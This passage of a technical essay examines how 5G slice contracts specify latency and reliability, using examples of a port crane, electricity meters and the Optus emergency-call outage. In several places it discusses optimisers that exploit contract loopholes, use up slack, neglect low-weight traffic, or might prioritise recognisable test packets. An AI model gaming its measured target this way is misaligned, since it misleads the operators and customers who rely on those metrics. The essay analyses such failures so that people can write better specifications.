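Their violated-interval ratio covers only periods when the service is available, and an operator may declare the service unavailable after a run of consecutive violated intervals. If that run lasts ten seconds, an hour-long outage adds at most about ten violated seconds to the ratio, and the other 3,590 are not counted. An operator that uses the ratio therefore has to limit unavailable time as well.

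### Measuring in the wrong place

The base station is a convenient place to measure delay, but measurements there cover only part of the route. Suppose a message from the crane takes 4 ms over the radio link, 5 ms through the transport network, 1 ms through the core network and 3 ms from there to the control program's server. Measuring only the radio link gives 4 ms. GSMA's delay budget ends at the edge of the core network, where the delay is 10 ms, so the operator just meets its promise even though the message takes 13 ms to reach the control program.

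An optimiser that can choose where the core software runs could widen the gap between the end-to-end delay and the delay measured at the base station. Moving the software to a cheaper data centre 1,000 km away adds about 5 ms in each direction, the time light takes to travel that far through fibre, but doesn't change the base station measurement.

The operator doesn't control everything on the route. 3GPP's *Performance requirements* lists transmission to a server outside the 5G system and data processing among the causes of delay. GSMA's template has an optional attribute for the last stretch to the server, but it covers only servers inside the operator's network and excludes the server's own processing time. A contract therefore has to name the two points between which the promise applies. Farrel and colleagues call these demarcation points and show that they can lie anywhere from inside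 the customer's equipment to inside the provider's.

Somebody has to be responsible for the total delay between those points. If the radio, transport and core parts each keep 99.999% of packets within their own share of the 10 ms, as many as 0.003% of packets may exceed the limit in at least one part, so only 99.997% can be guaranteed for the whole route. To guarantee 99.999% overall, each part would need about 99.9997%. Responsibility is also divided between organisations. In comments to the IETF, 3GPP noted that the IETF's slice controller is outside the scope of its own management system, which derives requirements for the transport network separately. ITU's *Framework for management of cross-domain network slices in IMT-2020 networks and beyond* (2026) addresses coordination between the access, transport and core networks.

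The most reliable measurement uses time stamps at both demarcation points. The clocks have to agree closely, since an error of 1 ms is a tenth of the limit. The stamps should be on real commands rather than special test packets sent by the operator, because software that can recognise test packets could give them priority.

### The clause in full

With these repairs, the port's promise might read as follows:

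> On each calendar day, and for each crane separately, at least 99.999% of the commands that the control program sends shall reach the crane within 10 ms. The one-way delay is measured using time stamps at the control program's server and at the crane's modem. A lost command counts as late. If the network refuses or drops a crane's session, 100 commands count as late for each second the crane has no session. No more than ten commands in a row may be late. The count excludes only traffic above 20 Mbps, sessions beyond the agreed number, and up to four hours of maintenance a month that both parties entered in the calendar a week ahead.

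The operator may not want to sign this. If commands to the crane take as long as messages from it, a typical command takes 13 ms, so the service would breach the clause on the first day. The two sides would not have discovered this from the short version until the crane was in use. With the full version, they can still move the server closer, or agree on 15 ms if the crane can work safely with that.

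## Latency promises: averages, percentiles and the worst cases

The port's clause limits how many commands may be late, but not how late they may be. It also uses a percentage, whereas much network software uses an average. The choice of statistic matters because an optimiser has no incentive to prevent delays that don't affect the statistic it optimises.

Suppose an operator promises delivery within 10 ms and sends 100 packets. Ninety-five arrive after 4 ms and five after 40 ms.

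| Statistic | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | total delay divided by the number of packets | 5.8 ms |
| 95th percentile | the smallest delay that at least 95% of packets do not exceed | 4 ms |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 95% | the average delay of the slowest 5% | 40 ms |

Only the CVaR is above 10 ms. Software that monitored only the mean or the 95th percentile would detect no problem, although five packets took four times as long as promised. Papers on the subject also use *value at risk* (VaR), a finance term for a percentile of losses. For delays, VaR at 95% is the 95th percentile.

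A higher percentile would help here, since the 96th is 40 ms, but any percentile is unaffected by how slow the packets beyond it are. If the five slow packets took 400 ms each, the 95th percentile would still be 4 ms, while the CVaR would rise to 400 ms.

CVaR also suits solvers, thanks to a formula by the mathematicians Rockafellar and Uryasev:

CVaR = the minimum over t of t + E[max(0, L − t)] / (1 − α)

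Here L is the delay, α is the confidence level (0.95 in the example) and E means the average. With t at 10 ms, the packets exceed t by 1.5 ms on average. Dividing by 0.05 gives 30 ms, and adding t gives 40 ms. A solver can treat t as one more setting to choose, and the formula keeps the problem convex if the delays are convex in the settings. Percentiles generally don't preserve convexity. *Waterfilling at the Edge* (2025) similarly uses CVaR to reformulate a percentile-based problem of dividing radio resources among terminals.

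### Choosing a statistic for the service

A crane command that arrives after 11 ms is about as useless as one that arrives after 400 ms, so the share of commands that arrive on time is quite a good measure of what the port needs. Someone loading a web page gets a little more annoyed with each extra tenth of a second, so an average over the slowest cases is a better measure for them.

A percentage target gives the optimiser no reason to help a packet that will be late anyway. *SLO-Aware Scheduling for Large Language Model Inferences* (2025) describes three requests to an AI model, one of which cannot meet its deadline. If the scheduler puts the hardest request first, only one of the three finishes in time. If it postpones that request, two finish in time, although the total delay rises from 2,700 to 2,900 ms. Postponing one such request is sensible, but if the hard cases always come from the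 same crane at the edge of the cell, the optimiser will let that crane's packets be late every time. The port's clause prevents this by counting each crane separately.

A limit on CVaR is stricter than the same limit on the percentile, because the average of the slowest 0.001% cannot be lower than the fastest of them. But it doesn't cap the worst delay. For the crane, the slowest 0.001% are 2,592 commands a month. If 2,591 of those took 4 ms, the last could take 15.6 seconds and the average would still be 10 ms. A contract that uses CVaR therefore needs a separate limit on the longest delay or gap.

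A latency promise also needs a rule for lost packets, which have no delay and so either make the CVaR infinite or have to be left out of the calculation. *Contextual Bandit-Based Decomposition of Network Slice Requirements under Cumulative Resource Budget Constraints* (Kobayashi, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) uses two conditions. In one example, at least 99.99% of the packets that arrive must have a delay of at most 5 ms, and a separate condition limits the share of packets that the network drops. If 99.99% of packets arrive and 99.99% of those are on time, about 99.98% of the packets sent arrive on time. The paper also notes that a slice description based on GSMA's template gives target values but not the probability with which a target must hold or the condition under which it applies.

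The second condition is necessary because dropping some requests can help a system complete more of the others on time. *PARD* (2026), a system for chains of AI models, drops requests early when they are likely to miss their deadline. Under overload, it completed between 12% and 133% more requests on time than the systems it was compared with.

CVaR is also easier to divide among the parts of a network. If the radio, transport and core parts keep the average latency of their slowest 0.001% to 2, 3 and 5 ms, the same average for the whole route is at most 10 ms, even if all three parts are slow at the same time. Percentiles don't add up like this, so each part needs a stricter percentage than the route. Kobayashi and colleagues also split 10 ms into 2, 3 and 5 ms, and they choose the stricter percentages by assuming that the parts fail independently.

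### Percentile promises and average-based software

An operator can promise a latency percentile and still run software that makes decisions using the mean. *Compass* (2026), which adjusts the configuration of AI workflows as load changes, has a target for the 95th percentile of response time. To decide when the queue is too long, it estimates the wait by multiplying the number of waiting requests by the mean time each one takes. The paper acknowledges that this estimate is exact only if every request takes the same time.

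The error can be large. Suppose a request is allowed to wait up to 5 ms and finds five others ahead of it, each needing 1 ms on average. The rule permits this queue. If the times follow an exponential distribution, as is commonly assumed (short times are frequent and long ones rare), the request has a 44% chance of waiting longer than 5 ms. The 95th percentile of its wait is 9.2 ms.

Some slicing research uses mean delay instead of a percentile. *Jamming-Resilient PRB Reservation for Latency-Critical O-RAN Network Slicing* (2026), for example, measures the performance of its latency-critical slice this way.

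Chergui, Carballo González and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Anchoring Bias in LLM-Based Agents for Energy-Efficient 6G Autonomous Networks*, give a formula that shows how far apart the statistics can be. For a simple queue with exponentially distributed delays,

CVaR = mean × (1 − ln a)

where a is the fraction of worst cases. The factor is about 4 for the slowest 5% and 12.5 for the slowest 0.001%. To keep the latter to 10 ms, the mean has to be 0.8 ms. If the mean itself is 10 ms, 37% of packets in such a queue take longer than that.

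### A learner with a percentage target

Tehrani and Alsoliman (2025), in *Percentile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning and Reward Based Personalization*, trained a policy on the percentage directly. Once a second, the policy raises or lowers the number of resource blocks that a slice requests. Its inputs include the recent share of packets on time, the mean and spread of their delays, and the signal quality. The aim is to use as few blocks as possible while keeping

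Pr(d > D) < ε

where d is a packet's delay, D is the limit and ε is the share of packets that may be late.

The reward they derived adds λε for each packet on time, subtracts λ(1 − ε) for each late one, and subtracts one point for each block. Here λ is a weight, and the packet terms are divided by the average number of arrivals. If ε is 0.1, a late packet costs nine times as much as a punctual one earns, so the packet terms cancel out when exactly 90% are on time. The average reward is

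λ × [Pr(d < D) − (1 − ε)] − N

with N the average number of blocks.

This is the familiar score plus a weighted constraint, but it has a flat stretch that makes learning hard. When a slice has very few blocks, every packet is late. One more block shortens the delays but brings none below the limit, so the policy is penalised for using the block and gains nothing. It learns to request fewer blocks until it requests none. Tehrani and Alsoliman call this the "unlearnable region". They changed the reward to add a bonus for extra blocks while the slice is below its target, and the bonus shrinks as the share of packets on time approaches the target. In their example, the best number of blocks was 55 with either reward.

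A CVaR target would have less trouble here, because CVaR falls whenever the slowest packets get faster, even if they are still late.

They then compared five policies in simulation, with a limit of 5 ms and a target of 90% on time:

| Policy | Average blocks | Packets on time | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner with the percentage target | 56.2 | 89% | 3.0 ms |
| Learner with a mean-delay target | 54.8 | 75% | 4.9 ms |
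| Simple rule that adds blocks after a miss | 54.7 | 78% | 4.5 ms |
| Fixed number for average demand | 60 | 72% | 6.0 ms |
| Fixed number for peak demand | 120 | 100% | 1.1 ms |

The learner with the mean target met its target, keeping average latency just below 5 ms, but a quarter of the packets were late. The percentage-based learner used only 2.5% more blocks and cut the share of late packets to 11%, but still missed its target by one percentage point. Only the fixed allocation for peak demand met that target, and it used more than twice as many blocks.

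A mean target of 3 ms might have worked nearly as well as the percentage. However, an engineer would have to find that number by trial and error, and probably again whenever the traffic changed, but could take the percentage straight from the contract.

The researchers also trained a policy on Colosseum, a large testbed in which real radios exchange signals through emulated wireless channels. After 20,000 decisions, which took about 83 minutes, the policy met a target of 80% on time. That target is far below 99.999%. At 99.999%, the crane would have about five late commands in 83 minutes, too few for a policy to learn much from.

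### Two agents, two limits

*LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested mean-based and CVaR-based decisions with language-model agents. One agent represented a broadband slice with a 50 ms delay limit, and the other represented a control slice, much like the crane's, with a 10 ms limit. The agents had to divide 100 MHz of radio bandwidth and 100 GHz of computing capacity, and both also tried to save energy. They could not negotiate the delay limits.

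The researchers ran 200 simulated negotiations of up to five rounds each. Broadband traffic averaged 90 Mbps and control traffic 40 Mbps, with bursts. Each agent had a digital twin, a simulation of the network that forecast the delays an allocation would produce. A small language model proposed an allocation, and a conventional control algorithm then adjusted it until the forecast met the agent's rule or resources ran out.

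The mean-based rule for the control slice required a forecast mean latency below 10 ms. It also classed any mean below 9.5 ms as a sign of wasted resources, so only a mean between 9.5 and 10 ms satisfied the agent's conditions.

The CVaR-based rule had more steps:

1. Calculate the average of the slowest 0.001% of forecast delays.
2. Calculate a confidence score, which is 1 minus the standard deviation of the delays divided by their mean, and never less than zero.
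3. If the score is below 0.9, divide the CVaR by the score, or by 0.1 if the score is lower than that.
4. Accept the allocation if the result is at most 80% of the limit, which is 8 ms for the control slice.
5. Treat resources as wasted only if the result is below 70% of that reduced limit, which is 5.6 ms.

For example, a forecast with a mean of 5 ms and a standard deviation of 1 ms has a confidence score of 0.8. If its CVaR is 7 ms, the rule inflates it to 8.75 ms, and the agent requests more resources even though 7 ms is below both limits. The 100 packets from the start of this section vary so widely that their score would be zero, and the rule would inflate their 95% CVaR from 40 to 400 ms.

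The mean-based agents broke the control slice's promise 11 times in 200 trials, and the CVaR-based agents never did. But the CVaR-based agents saved less energy, 2% to 15%, while the mean-based agents mostly saved between 26% and 30%.

It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from CVaR, because the second rule also had a safety margin and released resources more slowly. A rough calculation suggests that the margin mattered about as much as CVaR. The forecasts differ only in how much data each hertz of bandwidth carries, from 5 to 7 bits per second. If delay is inversely proportional to that amount, the worst forecast is only 19% above the mean. Switching from the mean to CVaR then lowers the highest acceptable mean from 10 to 8.4 ms, and the 80% margin lowers it to 6.7 ms.

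The inflation step probably did little. The same range gives a confidence score of about 0.90, right at the cut-off, and in a log printed with the paper, scores of 0.94 and 0.95 left the CVaR unchanged. Chergui and colleagues use the score to represent the twin's uncertainty about its own forecast, but it measures only how much the forecast delays vary. A twin with wrong traffic assumptions could produce a narrow range of wrong delays and still score close to 1.

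The paper presents neglect of rare events as a bias of language-model agents, but in this experiment the researchers programmed the first rule to use the mean. The results are fairly good evidence that an agent with a mean-based rule will run too close to the limit, but they don't show whether a language model would choose such a rule on its own.

### A 99.999th percentile of 7.4 ms

For the control slice, the paper gives a 99.999th percentile delay of 7.4 ms under mean-based agents and 4.4 ms under CVaR-based agents. The 7.4 ms figure is hard to reconcile with the 11 breaches. If it covered all the delays in the experiment, at most one in 100,000 could have exceeded 7.4 ms. Yet 5.5% of trials broke a 10 ms limit, and the paper describes delays of up to about 15 ms.

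Chergui and colleagues attribute the breaches to the "remaining 5% tail". That explanation would suit a 95th percentile better, but still not quite, because 11 breaches in 200 trials is 5.5%. With one delay per trial, the 95th percentile would be above 10 ms.

Perhaps the 7.4 ms is an average of percentiles calculated for each trial, in which case 11 trials could easily be above 10 ms. Or the percentile may describe forecasts, and the breaches what happened afterwards. The paper also sets the confidence level for CVaR at 0.99999 in the definition but 0.999999 in the list of contributions. The higher level covers the worst one in a million instead of the worst one in 100,000. With exponential delays, that would raise the CVaR from 12.5 to 14.8 times the mean.

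An operator who saw only the 7.4 ms figure would have approved the mean-based agents. An agreement that uses a 99.999th percentile therefore also has to specify which delays it covers, whether they are forecast or measured, and whether the calculation pools them or averages separate results. Averaging percentiles can hide one bad crane among ten. If the percentile is 5 ms for nine cranes and 40 ms for the tenth, the average is 8.5 ms.

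Two hundred trials are also far too few to measure a one-in-100,000 event directly. This problem is worse for services that send little data.

### Using up the slack

Even with the right statistic, an optimiser will tend to use whatever room the limit leaves. The log printed with Chergui and colleagues' paper shows the control slice's agent considering three allocations:

| Bandwidth | Computing | Forecast CVaR | Power |
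|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MHz | 20 GHz | 8.76 ms | 19.0 W |
| 23 MHz | 19.5 GHz | 9.31 ms | 17.9 W |
| 21 MHz | 18.5 GHz | 10.09 ms | 16.7 W |

It rejected the third because it exceeded 10 ms, and chose the second over the first because it used 1.1 W less. (This run apparently had no 80% margin, which would have ruled out all three.)

*A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025) encourages this behaviour. In its experiment, agents for a broadband slice and a control slice bargained over 60 MHz, again with latency limits of 50 and 10 ms. When each agent opened with the bandwidth its forecast required, the broadband delay stayed at about 10 ms, and energy savings did not rise above 12%. When the agents instead drew their opening bids at random, usually somewhat below the estimated need, broadband delays rose to as much as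 25 ms, and the median energy saving reached about 17.5%, with a peak of 25%. The control slice stayed within its limit.

The tutorial calls the unused part of the 50 ms allowance a waste. Its introduction also cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Both ideas are reasonable, but they conflict when the target is a delay limit.

For broadband, using the slack seems right. The operator knows from the threshold how much delay the customer will accept, and a film that plays from a buffer looks the same at 25 ms as at 10 ms. Using the slack can also benefit the customer. *EdgeServing* (2026) schedules neural networks that can stop after fewer layers. With a limit of 20 ms, it often stopped them early, and the 95th percentile latency was about 19 ms. With a limit of 70 ms, it ran more layers, and the 95th percentile reached 60 ms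 under heavy traffic.

A customer may come to rely on better service than the contract requires. A crane driver who has worked with a 4 ms delay for a year may well notice when a software update raises it to 9 ms, even though the operator is still keeping its promise. If the port values the shorter delay, it needs a second target, such as half of all commands within 5 ms, and will probably have to pay for it. Without a second target, the contract allows the optimiser to increase the delay as long as the existing target is still met.

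Percentage targets also leave room for an optimiser to reduce service. Tehrani and Alsoliman's revised reward falls as the share of packets arriving on time rises above the target, because the extra punctuality suggests that the slice is using too many blocks. A customer who agrees to 10% late packets should therefore expect about 10%, even when the network could do better.

An optimiser that uses all the slack also removes the protection it gives against forecast errors. To judge how close to the limit the optimiser can safely go, we need to know which latency statistic it uses. The tutorial lists CVaR latency among the quantities it tracks, but Chergui, Carballo González and colleagues, reporting a closely related experiment, attribute the use of slack to higher mean delays. A CVaR of 25 ms is half of the broadband limit, but if 25 ms is the mean and the exponential formula applies, the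 slowest 5% take 100 ms on average, twice the limit.

A safety margin reserves some slack that the optimiser cannot use. With a margin of 80%, the control slice's agent may plan for 8 ms, and the promise holds as long as the real figure is no more than 25% above the forecast. The 80% in the negotiation experiment is an example value, and an operator can choose a better one by comparing old forecasts with later measurements. If the measured CVaR was sometimes 40% above the forecast, the agent should plan for at most about 7 ms. As with the maintenance calendar, the optimiser must not be able to change the margin.

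## Services that send little data

The port's crane receives 100 commands a second, so an operator who measures the link soon knows whether it works. An electricity meter that reports every 15 minutes sends only 96 messages a day. That is too little traffic to affect an optimiser's score much, and the operator may take a long time to notice a fault.

### How much a meter reading weighs

A thousand meters that each send 1 kbit every 15 minutes together send about 1.1 kbit/s, which is 0.002% of the traffic in a cell that carries 50 Mbps. If every meter stopped sending, total throughput would fall from 50 to 49.999 Mbps. An ordinary fluctuation of 1% is about 450 times as large as that drop.

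At the earlier rates of 200 bits per resource block for meters and 1,000 for phones, dropping the readings would raise the score by only 0.009%. A solver would drop them for that gain just as it would for a larger one. A learned policy probably couldn't detect the gain among the fluctuations, so whether the readings got through would depend on the side effects of decisions the policy makes for other reasons.

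Energy-saving software could cut off meters in cellars, which send little data. Suppose that at three in the morning a cell carries only 5 Mbps, and the software can save 10% of the cell's electricity by switching off its low-frequency carrier. Phones can move to another carrier, but the meters can't, because only the low frequencies reach the cellars. If the software's score is data delivered divided by energy used, losing the meters lowers the score by 0.02%, while the energy saving raises it by 11%.

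How much weight the meters have in the score depends heavily on what the score counts. The table assumes 200 phones in the same cell, 12,000 bits per video packet, and three slices.

| What the score counts | Meters' share |
|---|---|
| Bits delivered | 0.002% |
| Packets delivered | 0.03% |
| Slices that meet their targets | 33% |
| Devices served | 83% |

An operator could keep counting bits and give meter bits a higher weight. Each meter bit would need a weight of 4,500 for losing all the readings to matter as much as losing a tenth of the broadband traffic. The optimiser could then raise its score a lot by making the meters send everything twice, unless the score excludes duplicates. Measuring each slice's shortfall as a fraction of its own target is simpler, and makes losing half the readings count as much as losing half the video.

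### When the score leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general result about scores that omit something people value. It describes the world by L attributes, such as the quality of each service, and assumes that people always prefer more of each one. Each attribute has a minimum, and limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. The optimiser's score depends on only some of the attributes, and it rises whenever one of those rises.

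The paper's first theorem is that if the optimisation settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the state would not be final, because the optimiser could improve the score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that the score includes.

The gains elsewhere might be worth this, but the paper's second theorem gives conditions under which they are not. Suppose that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level of value u, the feasible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set.) Then optimising an incomplete score eventually brings the world down to any given level of value, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The closed and bounded condition is also necessary for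 this to hold for every incomplete score. It tends to be met when each attribute adds less value, relative to the resources it uses, the more of it there is. In the paper's example, a content recommender optimises two of the four things its designers care about. Whichever two they choose, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls.

A mobile network meets these assumptions only in part. Services compete for the same blocks when the cell is full, but the theorem also assumes that more resources can always raise the score, and customers' demand for video is limited. At three in the morning, an optimiser that maximises throughput can serve every phone and still have blocks left for the meters, so it gains nothing by withholding blocks from them. Adding energy to the score removes this protection, because the optimiser can then improve its score by leaving spare capacity unused.

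Total throughput also gives the meters a tiny weight rather than omitting them entirely, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. If the meters have a weak signal, the outcome in a full cell is the same, because each block goes to whichever device can send the most bits with it. Meters with a better signal than the phones would get blocks first, so their low volume would do them no harm. Nobody would expect this from the theorem alone.

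The possible loss is limited too, because the network can't deliver fewer than zero messages. The harm from losing every message depends on the service. If no electricity readings arrive for a day, the company can estimate them, but if fire alarms don't get through for a day, people could die. The mathematics therefore gives good reason to expect neglect in a busy cell, but little basis for judging how much harm it does.

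One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine is to hold every omitted attribute at its starting level, so that any gain in a suitably chosen score is a real gain. They consider this hard in general because the list of things people value is long and partly unknown. It is easier for a network operator, at least for services with a contract, because the operator can look up what it has promised.

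Alternatively, people can revise the score at regular intervals so that it contains whatever matters most at the time. This works if the optimiser neither wastes resources nor changes the world too fast for people to react. In the model, people see the full state of the world at each revision, including everything outside the score, so an operator that leaves meters out of the score still has to measure them.

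### The same minimum for everyone

A minimum data rate for each slice may look like an easy way to protect the small ones. *SlicePlanner* (Al-Chaab, Younis and Pompili, 2026) simulated three slices, including one that served six machine-type devices, and required at least 2 Mbps for each. The paper used equal rates so that the slices would differ only in their latency limits, which is reasonable in an experiment.

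A 2 Mbps minimum would work badly as a promise to the electricity company, because it is 1,800 times what the 1,000 meters send. If the operator measures the traffic delivered, the slice is always in breach, even when every reading arrives. If the operator measures the capacity reserved, the slice takes up 4% of a 50 Mbps cell, and the operator can keep the promise even on a day when no meter connects. In the simulation, the minimum applied to downlink traffic, from the network to the device, whereas meters mostly send data to the network.

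### What to measure instead

The most useful indicator for meters is the share of expected messages that arrive by a deadline, say within an hour. A count of messages sent over the network isn't enough to measure this, because a meter that can't connect sends nothing. But meters keep to a schedule, so the electricity company knows how many readings to expect and can count how many arrive in time. A thousand meters, for example, should produce 96,000 readings a day. If ten of them are in cellars and lose their connection for good, the company receives 99% of the readings it expects, while the network's own count may still show 100%.

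That 99% might meet the contract, so each meter, like each crane, needs its own limit, such as no more than a day of silence. Alarms don't send messages on a schedule, so silence may only mean that nothing has triggered them. The usual solution is to have each alarm send a short test message at fixed intervals, so that a missing message is evidence of a fault.

As at the port, the operator should also count refused and slow connection attempts. Average traffic doesn't show when these attempts bunch together. If all 1,000 meters wake up on the quarter hour, they make 1,000 attempts at once and then none for 15 minutes. A base station sets aside some radio capacity for devices to request a connection, and an optimiser can make room for video by reducing this share. Meters probably have the most trouble connecting during a power cut, when many of them send a last message at the same time and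 people reach for their phones. The operator should therefore report the success rate in the busiest minute as well as the monthly average.

Coverage is the share of installed devices that can reach the network. Maps of coverage by area or population are less useful because they can show a street as covered when its cellars are not. Software that tilts an antenna to improve download speeds may cut off a few utility meters at the edge of the cell. A phone user can walk out of the dead spot, but a meter stays disconnected until somebody moves it or changes the antenna back.

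Battery use matters for devices without mains power, such as many water meters. Suppose a battery lasts ten years and four fifths of its energy goes into sending readings. If new network settings force the meter to repeat messages, doubling the energy each reading takes, the battery lasts about five and a half years. Every reading still arrives on time, so the delivery figures don't reveal the problem. The water company finds out years later, when it has to replace thousands of batteries early. The operator can detect the problem much sooner by tracking how often devices repeat a message and how long their radios stay on.

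### How long it takes to know

Even the right indicator is slow when there are few messages to count. If each message fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n messages all arrive is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 messages without a failure, an operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that it is below 1 in 100,000, the operator needs 300,000 messages without a failure.

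| Traffic | Time to show under 1% | Time to show under 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Crane, 100 commands a second | 3 seconds | 50 minutes |
| 1,000 meters together | 4.5 minutes | 3 days |
| One meter | 3 days | 8.6 years |
| One alarm that sends a message a month | 25 years | 25,000 years |

These times assume no failures. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the operator would need about 470,000 messages. A service that just meets the target, failing on average once in 100,000 messages, has only a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 without a failure, so a service must be much better than its target to be likely to pass the test quickly.

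Failures also tend to happen at the same time, which weakens the evidence further. When the optimiser switches off a carrier, all the meters that depend on it fail in the same quarter of an hour. In the extreme case where the 1,000 meters always succeed or fail together, three days of readings amount to 300 independent observations, enough to show that fewer than 1% of quarter-hours are bad. Showing that fewer than 1 in 100,000 are bad would take 8.6 years, as it does for one meter.

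Meanwhile, the optimiser keeps changing the network. If it picks new settings every 15 minutes, three days of readings cover nearly 300 different settings, and a good overall record doesn't prove that each one is safe. An operator that wants to sell a very reliable alarm service can't realistically prove that reliability from the alarms' own traffic. The operator needs test messages, or a protection that doesn't depend on estimating the failure rate.

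### Emergency calls in Australia

Failures of rare but vital traffic have occurred on a real network without showing up in network-wide figures, though no optimiser caused them. Shortly after midnight on 18 September 2025, the Australian operator Optus and its contractor Nokia began work on a firewall upgrade. RNZ (2025) reports that the procedure they used shut down key equipment without redirecting calls. Ordinary calls were soon rerouted, but many calls to Triple Zero, the emergency number, were not.

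The failure lasted about 14 hours and mainly affected South Australia, Western Australia and the Northern Territory. TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week*, summarising an independent review by Kerry Schott, reports that 150 of 605 attempted emergency calls connected. In a statement of 21 September, which Australia's Department of Infrastructure later released, Optus expressed sorrow for four people who had died and "could not reach emergency services in their time of need". The communications regulator, ACMA (2026), has since taken Optus to court, alleging that it breached two legal obligations on 1,005 occasions.

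The review found that Optus monitored emergency calls using nationwide totals, which masked the failures in individual states, and that more detailed monitoring would have exposed them earlier. This is consistent with Optus's first account, in which the company said that ordinary calls were connecting and national call volumes showed no sign of a problem.

Telstra, which answers Triple Zero calls from all networks, did not notice the outage either. It takes about 32,000 calls a day, and iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that Telstra found that the change in volume was within normal daily variation. The 455 calls that never connected were 75% of the attempts during the outage but only 1.4% of an average day's calls. Telstra also told a parliamentary inquiry that it had no evidence of missed or failed calls in its own systems, as one would expect,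 since the failed calls never reached them.

Relying on national totals was only part of the problem. TelSoc recounts that alerts began minutes after the work started, and Nokia dismissed the first as a result of the planned change. A check after the work showed call failures rising, but nobody acted on it. Five customers rang Optus to report that they could not reach Triple Zero, and staff escalated none of the calls. People might have ignored a state-by-state display too. But they had several other warnings, whereas software that evaluated the change only by national call volume would have received none and would have kept the change.

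Five complaints were significant even for a company with millions of customers, because there should be almost no complaints of this kind when emergency calls are working. Optus could have checked each one with a single test call. It has since made it compulsory to escalate such complaints.

It also began to monitor call volumes and failure rates by state. TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* (2026) reports that Optus now makes about 2,000 test calls a day across much smaller regions. If there were 300 regions, each would get a test call about every three and a half hours. That is enough to catch a collapse like the one in September, because when three quarters of calls fail, the chance that two consecutive test calls succeed is about 6%. Small faults would take much longer to find, since by the 3/n rule each region would need 45 days of successful calls to show a failure rate below 1%.

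Test calls on a healthy network can also miss settings that do harm only during a fault. One such setting is the timer that controls how long a phone keeps trying to connect an emergency call before it looks for an alternative. Other Australian operators set it to between 150 and 600 seconds, but Optus had shortened it to 10 so that some phones that had trouble reconnecting after a failed call could retry sooner. The review found that the short timer appears to have made phones less likely to reach another network during the outage. To find such a problem beforehand, an operator has to shut down part of a test network and try to call from it with many different phones.

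## Constraints on long-run averages

An operator who can't work out a safe penalty weight can instead state how much failure is acceptable and let an algorithm search for the weight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of learned control in radio networks, calls this kind of constrained learning the predominant way to handle service-level agreements and similar requirements. But the limit on failure usually applies to an average, so a service can fail for an hour a day and still have a good average.

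### Reward, cost and a limit

The mathematical model is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It has the states, actions and rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning, and "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The model adds a second number at each step, the *cost*, which measures how badly a service did. The software looks for the policy that maximises

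E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

subject to

E[(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T) / T] ≤ C

where r is the reward at each step, c the cost, T the number of steps and C the limit. E means the average over many runs of the same policy. A network with several services can have a separate cost and limit for each.

For the port's crane, the cost might be 1 in any period when a burst fails and 0 otherwise, with its long-run average limited to 1%. This rules out a policy that fails in 2% of periods, however much video it carries. In theory, this removes the exchange rate between breaches and throughput. But like the port's monthly percentage, the limit doesn't restrict when the failures happen.

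*CLARA* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) separates cumulative constraints, such as one on average throughput, from instantaneous ones, such as one on latency, which must hold in every time slot. The systems below mostly limit averages, even for services with deadlines.

### How the multiplier moves

The usual algorithm gives each cost a weight λ, the multiplier, and trains the policy to maximise reward minus λ times cost. After each round it adjusts the weight:

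new λ = max(0, λ + step × (average cost in the round − C))

The multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

Take the crane's reserve again. Lending it out gains 18 points a period, bursts come in 10% of periods, and the contract tolerates failure in 1%. The software lends whenever λ is below 180. If λ starts at 95 and the step is 1,000, the first four rounds go like this:

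| Round | Multiplier | Average penalty for lending | Lends? | Periods with a failure | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 9.5 points | yes | 10% | +90 |
| 2 | 185 | 18.5 points | no | 0% | −10 |
| 3 | 175 | 17.5 points | yes | 10% | +90 |
| 4 | 265 | 26.5 points | no | 0% | −10 |

After that, the multiplier falls by 10 a round until it returns to 175 in round 13, and the cycle repeats. The software lends in one round out of ten, so bursts fail in 1% of periods, exactly the rate the contract allows. No fixed charge per breach could achieve this rate.

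The multiplier also adapts to traffic that nobody predicted. If bursts became half as common, the break-even weight would rise to 360. Starting from λ = 175, the algorithm would lend for five rounds and then stop because λ had reached 375. The crane would have five bad rounds, but nobody would have to recalculate anything.

Whether the port would accept the result depends on the length of a round. If a round lasts a day, the crane works perfectly for nine days, and on the tenth every burst fails. (The example assumes that the software finds the best policy at once and that bursts arrive at exactly their average rate. Real learning is slower and less regular, but the alternation is not a product of these simplifications.)

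### Problems that no fixed weights solve

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that for some constrained problems, no set of fixed weights leads the software to a solution. In the paper's example, a robot moves between a base and two areas, A and B. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each area and as much of the rest as possible at the base. It can stay in an area but can't stay at the base for two steps in a row.

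Suppose the designer gives one point for each step at the base and chooses weights for A and B:

- If both weights are below 1, the robot returns to the base as often as it can, which is half the time. That leaves only half for A and B together, when they need two thirds.
- If the weight for A is above 1 and larger than the weight for B, the robot stays in A for ever. The reverse happens if B has the larger weight.
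- If both weights are exactly 1, every policy scores the same, so the score gives no reason to choose the right one.

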